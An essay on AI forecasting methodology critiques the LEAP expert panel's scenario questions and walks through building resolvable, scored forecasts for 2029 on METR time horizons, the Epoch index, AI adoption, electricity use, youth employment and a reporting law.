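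The options may also influence what respondents consider normal. If the lowest of three descriptions includes household robots, a respondent may treat that as the cautious forecast and raise her own estimate. Bouchard pointed to an earlier survey by the institute, in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million.

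Murphy thought this mostly showed how badly people handle very small probabilities. That is probably right, so the example doesn't show that the scenarios had a similar effect. The institute could test whether they did by giving a randomly chosen half of the panel a fourth option and comparing how much probability each half puts on "moderate" and "rapid".

### When a panel should settle the question

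A forecaster who can write a factual test should usually prefer it to a panel's judgement. In the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the order didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. Anyone can check that verdict, though some people may find it too strict. A panel might have split over whether the order was close enough.

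No such test exists for the general level of AI progress. A formula could combine benchmark scores with measures of robots and scientific discoveries, but someone would have to choose the weights years in advance, and by 2030 AI might have reached the maximum score on every benchmark in it. Experts who have seen the results can take such changes into account. A panel is also better than a single judge, such as Nick Bostrom in the 2022 tournament's question about AGI, because one person's unusual opinion has less influence.

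LEAP needs some ruling of this kind because some of its other forecasts depend on the scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, on the tenth wave, reports that the median expert expects the average American chatbot user would want $1,500 a month to give up AI in 2030 if progress is rapid. A grader who knew the exact sum would still have to decide whether progress had been rapid before scoring the forecast.

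The eighth wave had a better-worded question about the panel's judgement. Panelists gave the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. This is a yes-or-no event, so a probability is the natural answer. The median was 80%, and the median expert who assumed it would happen expected it by 2050.

That wording still has two problems. The question defined AGI partly as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A footnote in the institute's summary instead refers to "top human performance", which is a higher standard. Also, few of today's panelists will be able to vote in the 2090s.

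Applied to the scenarios, a better version could have two parts:

> 1. How likely is each of these four descriptions to be the closest match to AI progress on December 31, 2030: less than slow, slow, moderate, rapid?
> 2. In January 2031, the institute will show the same four descriptions to every expert who answered this survey and ask which is closest. How likely is it that more than half of those who reply will choose "rapid"? The question is void if fewer than 100 reply.

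Anna would answer 25% to both parts for "rapid", while Ben would answer 80% to the first and 0% to the second. Nobody can score the first part objectively, but the answers show what each believes about AI. The second part can be scored with the Brier rule. titotal also suggested asking respondents how many panelists would agree with them if progress did turn out to be rapid. Ben's answer to that would explain why his first two are so far apart.

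The second part names the voters because "LEAP panelists" could mean different people by then. The institute planned to run the panel through 2028, so it would have to call its members back two years later, and some will have left. If the sceptics lose interest first, "rapid" could win a majority without anyone changing their mind. The voters will also be judging their own forecasts, and someone who gave "rapid" a 90% chance in 2025 has a reason to choose it in 2031. The institute could avoid this by recruiting other experts who never made a forecast.

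## Writing a forecast for the end of 2029, step by step

LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress depends on what its panelists will think in 2030. A forecaster can avoid much of this problem by choosing quantities that someone already publishes. The forecast below does this for 31 December 2029, starting from figures available in November 2026. Its percentiles and probabilities only illustrate the method, and a reader who disagrees with an assumption can change it and recalculate.

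### Seven questions on ability, use and effects

AI systems' test performance, their use and the effects of that use are separate matters, and in late 2026 the gaps between them were large. METR's best published reading for the 80% time horizon, from May, was 3.1 hours. Naam estimates from company data that AI had the same 80% success rate on real research tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real work from Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, although two had the highest scores on its Capabilities Index.

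METR found a similar gap when it added more open-ended tasks to its tests in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. A forecaster who predicts a long time horizon and then concludes that AI will replace office workers has therefore skipped several steps, and each step needs its own question.

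OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures AI use inside an AI company by estimating how often agents complete research tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. To measure use outside AI companies, the US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. The share that said they do rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026.

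The questions about effects cover electricity, jobs and law. LEAP's starting figure for AI's share of US electricity was 1%. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. OpenAI argues that the government should require AI companies to report how much AI is speeding up their own research. A forecaster could turn that proposal into a precise question about a law.

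| Subject | Question for the end of 2029 | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Longest 80% time horizon of any released AI system | 3.1 hours, May 2026 |
| Ability | Highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 167, September 2026 |
| Use | OpenAI agents' success rate on four-to-eight-hour research tasks | 35%, October 2026 |
| Use | Share of US firms that use AI | 22%, August 2026 |
| Effect | AI's share of US electricity, almost all of it in data centres | About 1% |
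| Effect | Employment gap for 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs | 19%, August 2026 |
| Effect | A US federal law that requires companies to report AI's role in their AI research | None |

Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra the score of 167. It may already be out of date, because OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports.

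### From 3.1 hours to a range for 2029

If the time horizon starts at *H₀* and doubles every *T* months, then after *m* months it is

$$H=H_0\times 2^{m/T}$$

From the end of May 2026 to the end of 2029 is 43 months. The difficult choice is *T*, the doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's measure, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. Newsroom America gives four months for METR's chart before the November update. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives 3.6 months for the new chart. The last row below is an assumption about what a slowdown might look like.

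| Doubling time | Doublings in 43 months | 80% horizon at the end of 2029 | In human working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 11.9 | 12,000 hours | 6 years |
| 4 months | 10.75 | 5,300 hours | 2.7 years |
| 7 months | 6.1 | 220 hours | 5.5 weeks |
| 12 months | 3.6 | 37 hours | Just under a week |

The doubling time affects the result far more than the starting value does. Naam puts the May reading at 4 hours instead of 3.1, which would raise every result by 29%. Shortening the doubling time from 4 months to 3.6 more than doubles the result.

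The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a rough check on these rates. Naam cites a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the index. If the index rises by *r* points a year, the doubling time in months is then

$$T=\frac{12\times 5}{r}=\frac{60}{r}$$

According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, which gives doubling times of 7.5 and 4 months. Epoch AI later found a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, which gives 4.3 months. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which gives 3.7 months. The two main rates for the time horizon therefore closely match the rates for two periods in the index. This is somewhat reassuring,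 but both measures rely on tidy tests and could share the same faults.

Recent results favour the faster rate. In May, METR put the best 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. Four months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that it can finish tasks that take a person about a work week (about 40 hours). In four months, a 16-hour horizon would have grown to 32 hours at the faster rate and 24 at the slower one. This evidence is weak because the report is second-hand, METR changed the tasks, and Faisal doesn't give the success rate.

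The main argument for the slower rate is that the recent acceleration may have come from higher spending, which companies can't keep multiplying every year until 2029. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up at Anthropic. But METR attributes most of that speed-up to AI itself, and that effect could grow stronger.

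Suppose the forecaster gives a 40% chance that the horizon doubles every four months, 35% that it doubles every seven months, and 25% that a deliberate slowdown makes it double every twelve months. Averaging the three resulting horizons would give about 2,200 hours, nearly all of it from the four-month case. It is better to work in doublings and add up the probability that the horizon falls below each length.

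Each branch also needs a spread. A standard deviation of 1.5 doublings means a result could easily be almost three times higher or lower than the branch predicts. Measurement noise alone accounts for a good part of this spread. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings.

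With *d* for the number of doublings above 3.1 hours and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that the horizon is below *d* is

$$F(d)=0.40\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d-10.75}{1.5}\right)+0.35\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d-6.14}{1.5}\right)+0.25\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d-3.58}{1.5}\right)$$

A spreadsheet can find where this equals 10%, 50% and 90%.

| Horizon | Chance of a lower result at 4 months | At 7 months | In a slowdown | Weighted total |
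|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 hours | 0% | 2% | 37% | 10% |
| 400 hours | 1% | 72% | 99% | 50% |
| 11,000 hours | 76% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

The forecast is therefore a median of 400 hours, or ten working weeks, with an 80% range from 26 to 11,000 hours. That range is very wide, but anyone who publishes a much narrower one has to explain how they chose between four months and seven months.

The forecaster should also compare the result with other people's forecasts. The formula gives a 98% chance of reaching an 80% horizon of eight hours by the end of 2029, while the LEAP experts' median forecast is a 50% chance by 2030. Most of the disagreement probably comes from the panel's older starting point, but a forecaster who takes the panel seriously could add a fourth branch in which progress nearly stops.

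### The other six numbers

The same weights work for the Epoch index. Over the 40 months from September 2026 to the end of 2029, a rise of 14 points a year takes the best score from 167 to about 214, and 8 points a year takes it to about 194. A horizon that doubles every twelve months corresponds to 5 points a year, which takes the score to about 184. With a standard deviation of 7.5 points in each branch (1.5 doublings at 5 points each), the percentiles are 181, 198 and 219.

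A straight line through OpenAI's success rates of 13% and 35% would pass 100% in the summer of 2028, so the forecast uses the odds of success (successes divided by failures), which have no upper limit. The odds rose by a factor of 3.6 in seven months, and at that rate agents would succeed on 99.8% of these tasks by the end of 2029. If the logarithm of the odds grew only a quarter as fast, the figure would be 75%. According to the Russian report, OpenAI's staff may also have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If they keep handing over harder ones, the success rate could stay flat while the agents get much better. A median of 85% with a range from 55% to 97% allows for this.

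Five more eight-month periods take the Census survey to December 2029. Adding four percentage points in each period gives 42%, while multiplying by 22/18 in each gives 60%. Adoption often starts fast and then slows, so the illustration uses 42% as the median and 60% as the 90th percentile.

LEAP's median expert expected AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030. If the starting figure of 1% refers to 2025, growth at a constant annual rate would bring the share to 4.7% in 2029, so 5% is a reasonable median. The forecast for young workers has less evidence to draw on. A hiring boom could close much of the gap, while better AI agents could widen it. The illustration uses a median of 23%, with a range from 8% to 40%.

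A forecaster has no trend to extrapolate for the law. OpenAI supports such a requirement, but its support isn't enough to get a bill through Congress, and President Trump has opposed slowing AI development. A new president will take office in January 2029, which leaves less than a year for a change of policy to become law. The illustration uses a probability of 25%.

### When the measure stops working

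In May, METR trusted its readings only up to 16 hours, and even the 10th percentile of the forecast is 26 hours. One of the most important parts of the question is therefore a rule for what happens if the measure stops working.

To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could hardly say how much further its abilities went. METR also has to know how long each task would take a person. For the version it introduced in January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. The new tasks of November 2026 are much longer, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still report that these abilities are getting harder to measure.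 Timing one person on a 5,300-hour task would take more than two and a half years, even if they worked on it full-time.

One possible rule is:

> The forecast uses METR's newest set of tasks, whatever its name. A system counts if its developer released it by December 31, 2029, and METR published a reading for it by March 31, 2030. If METR calls readings above a certain length unreliable, a higher reading counts only as "longer than that length". To settle a threshold above that length, the grader takes the last reliable reading and doubles it once for every five points the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen since then. This estimate settles the question only if it is at least four times the threshold or at most a quarter of it. Otherwise the question is void.

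Suppose the threshold is 160 hours, a working month, and METR's last reliable reading is 60 hours in 2028. If the best index score then rises by 20 points, the estimate is 960 hours, six times the threshold, and the answer is Yes. If it rises by only 10 points, the estimate is 240 hours, 1.5 times the threshold, and the question is void. The factor of four is needed because the five-point rule comes from models with much shorter horizons, and nobody knows whether it will still hold.

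The forecast allows three months after the deadline because METR takes at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model and skips some models altogether. In the summer of 2026, METR had no measurements for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

Benchmarks fail in other ways too. In December 2025, *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) gave an 85% chance that an AI would score over 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using the benchmark. Its audit found that models had seen some of the problems in training, and that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it checked, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly but had never seen the tests might therefore have scored only about 84%. This may partly explain why scores stopped near 81% at the end of 2025. A score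 above 90% would have been partly a sign that the model had seen the answers in training.

A clause for this kind of failure could switch the question to the maintainers' corrected version. If they don't release one within six months, the question could switch to a second benchmark that the forecaster named at the start. The second benchmark needs its own threshold, since 90% on one test may be much harder to reach than 90% on another.

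Tier 4 of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath stopped being useful for forecasting because AI solved nearly all of it. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the set saturated. A forecast of "over 50% by 2029" would have come true early and would need no replacement. But a forecaster who had asked for the best score in 2029 would now have a question with almost no uncertainty left. A clause in the question could state that once any system passes 95%, the question closes with that result and a new one opens on a harder set. The new question should have its own probability and be scored separately.

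The Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, from AI in producing goods or services to AI in any business function, so more firms can answer yes without changing what they do. If the Bureau changes the wording again, the grader can convert the threshold by comparing results from before and after. For example, if 20% of firms say yes to the old wording and 28% say yes to the new one a few weeks later, the odds have risen from 0.25 to 0.39, a factor of 1.56. A threshold of 42% has odds of 0.72, which become 1.13, so the new threshold is 53%. Multiplying the percentages directly would be simpler but could push a high threshold above 100%.

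The table gives the entries that the forecaster would publish.

| Question | 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles | If the source fails or changes | Unclear case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 26, 400 and 11,000 hours | The rule above | Several models working together count if METR lists them as one system |
| Epoch index | 181, 198 and 219 | Convert the new scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as now | The central estimate counts, however wide its interval |
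| OpenAI agents | 55%, 85% and 97% | Void if OpenAI publishes no figure for 2029 | A new method counts only if OpenAI also recalculates October 2026 |
| US firms | 30%, 42% and 60% | Convert the percentiles by odds | Average of the last three results of 2029, with every firm counting equally |
| Electricity | 2.5%, 5% and 9% | Midpoint of the newest range from a US national laboratory | Data centres with their own power plants count |
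| Young workers | 8%, 23% and 40% | Void if no update covers late 2029 | The list of exposed jobs stays fixed, and the cause of the gap doesn't matter |
| Reporting law | 25% chance | Official record of federal laws | State laws, presidential orders and voluntary agreements don't count |

Figures for electricity and employment often appear late, so those questions stay open until the end of 2030. The others close on 31 March 2030.

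### A slowdown as a separate branch

In 2026, Dario Amodei called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown in AI development. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. If a forecast ignores the possibility of a slowdown and the horizon reaches only 30 hours, readers won't know whether the forecaster misjudged the technology or the politics.

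The forecaster can separate the two by giving one probability for the slowdown and others for what happens with and without it. The slowdown needs criteria of its own, such as:

> For at least six months in a row between January 1, 2027 and June 30, 2029, a law, government order or signed agreement prevents at least three of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from starting training runs larger than their largest so far.

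The weights from the time-horizon forecast then give the chance that the 80% horizon reaches 160 hours.

| Branch | Chance of the branch | Chance of 160 hours or more within it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown, doubling every 4 months | 40% | Almost 100% | 40 points |
| No slowdown, doubling every 7 months | 35% | 62% | 22 points |
| Slowdown | 25% | 8% | 2 points |
| Total | 100% | | 64% |

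Without a slowdown, the chance is 62 of 75 points, or 82%. The headline number therefore has to satisfy

$$0.75\times 0.82+0.25\times 0.08\approx 0.64$$

If the forecaster had put 75% at the top of the page because it felt right, this check would expose the mistake. She would then have to raise the 82%, lower the chance of a slowdown or abandon the 75%. The forecast for the law needs the same check. A slowdown would probably come with new legislation, so the chance of the law might be 50% with a slowdown and 17% without one. Weighted by the chance of a slowdown, these average about 25%.

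The difference between the two branches, 82% minus 8%, doesn't measure the effect of a slowdown, because governments are more likely to act after AI has improved alarmingly fast. The horizon could therefore be quite long by the time a slowdown begins.

Only the branch that happens can be scored, and the other becomes void, so the chance of the condition matters. Ren and Khoja give a 75% chance of a therapy that substantially slows ageing before 2040, on the condition that humanity still exists. They don't give the chance of that condition beside the claim. The overall chance of people living to see the therapy would be about 68% if the condition had a 90% chance, and 45% if it had a 60% chance.

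### What goes on the published page

The page can start with a short story, because most readers won't begin with a table. Each claim in the story has a letter that leads to its entry in the register, which is the list of questions with criteria and probabilities. Ren and Khoja's list is a useful model for the register, because many of its entries have a date, a threshold and examples of what would count. Two questions about mathematics also have a named judge, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto. Some of the other criteria are looser. One requires people to "widely" acknowledge that AI almost never invents facts, and two careful graders could disagree about whether that has happened.

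The forecaster's reasons come next, with the rates and weights, so that a reader who prefers a different doubling time can recalculate. It also helps to write down in advance what would change the forecast. By the end of 2027, 19 months after the starting point, doubling every four months gives 83 hours and doubling every seven months gives 20. Suppose METR's reading is 20 hours and there has been no slowdown. With a standard deviation of one doubling at that date, the reading is about 0.12 times as likely at the faster rate as at the slower one. The two rates began at 40% and 35%, so the new chance of the faster one, still assuming no slowdown, is

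$$\frac{0.40\times 0.12}{0.40\times 0.12+0.35\times 1}\approx 12\%$$

It was 53% before. Publishing the calculation in 2026 makes it harder for the forecaster to excuse the disappointing reading a year later.

Forecasters should date each update and keep the old numbers visible. Cotra did this well in 2026. In January, she forecast the year's best 50% horizon with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. She had set her median above the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, in case progress was speeding up. When METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she gave her second thoughts in a separate post dated 5 March. Graders should score original forecasts and updates separately, because an update made in November 2029 is much easier to get right.

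The page also names the grader, a backup grader and the scoring rule. For AI Digest's 2025 survey, Eli Lifland resolved the questions and chose the scoring method, and he also entered forecasts. According to the AI Futures Project, he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason. Anonymity keeps him from claiming a good rank, but a grader who makes no forecasts would be better.

The forecast about the law gets a Brier score, and the forecasts of quantities get the same percentile penalty as the Office Task Set forecast. For the time horizon, the grader should measure misses in doublings. A result of 1,600 hours, for example, would be well inside the range.

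| Percentile | Penalty in hours | Penalty in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10th, 26 hours | 157 | 0.59 |
| 50th, 400 hours | 600 | 1.00 |
| 90th, 11,000 hours | 940 | 0.28 |

When errors are measured in hours, the 90th percentile receives the largest penalty, even though it is closer to the result than the 10th percentile when errors are measured as ratios. A forecaster scored this way would do best to focus only on the top of her range. The page should also score a forecast of no change and one that continues the recent trend, so that readers can see whether her forecast did better than either.

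### One paragraph of Young's story, rewritten

At the start of Young's story, the narrator wakes up near midday. AI progress is faster than ever, though he has got used to it. There has perhaps been a huge recession, and otherwise the West feels more stable than in 2024. Here is the same scene with claims that a grader can settle:

> It's nearly noon on December 31, 2029. AI is still improving, though this wasn't its fastest year (A, 75%). The best systems can usually finish a job that would take me a month (B, 64%), and I no longer find that strange. I had saved for a worldwide slump, but the world economy has grown every year since 2026 (C, 85%). The West feels calmer to me than it did in 2024.

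| Claim | What settles it | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|
| A | The best score on the Epoch index rose by less in 2029 than in at least one year from 2024 to 2028. | A record year has perhaps a 55% chance if the horizon keeps doubling every four months and 5% otherwise, or 25% overall. |
| B | The 80% horizon is at least 160 hours, under the rule for METR's readings. | The three branches add up to 64%. |
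| C | The International Monetary Fund's report of April 2030 shows growth in world output in 2027, 2028 and 2029. | World output fell in only two years from 1980 to 2025, 2009 and 2020. That gives about an 87% chance of three years without a fall. |

Young's narrator thinks AI progress is faster than ever. The narrator here says the opposite, because the weights make a record year unlikely. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development could reasonably restore the original sentence and give it a higher probability. Claim C is also stricter than Young's. He gave 30% to a global recession, a term many economists would use for a year in which world output grew slowly without shrinking, so his 30% and the 15% implied here don't necessarily conflict.

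The last sentence has no letter because only the narrator knows how the West feels to him. A story needs a few sentences like this, and leaving them unscored does no harm if readers can tell which ones they are.

The rewritten paragraph took far more work than the original. At an hour per entry, Young's 49 percentages would have taken him more than a working week. A writer with less time could write full criteria for the ten most important claims and leave the others as plain percentages, as long as the page shows which ten before anyone knows the results.
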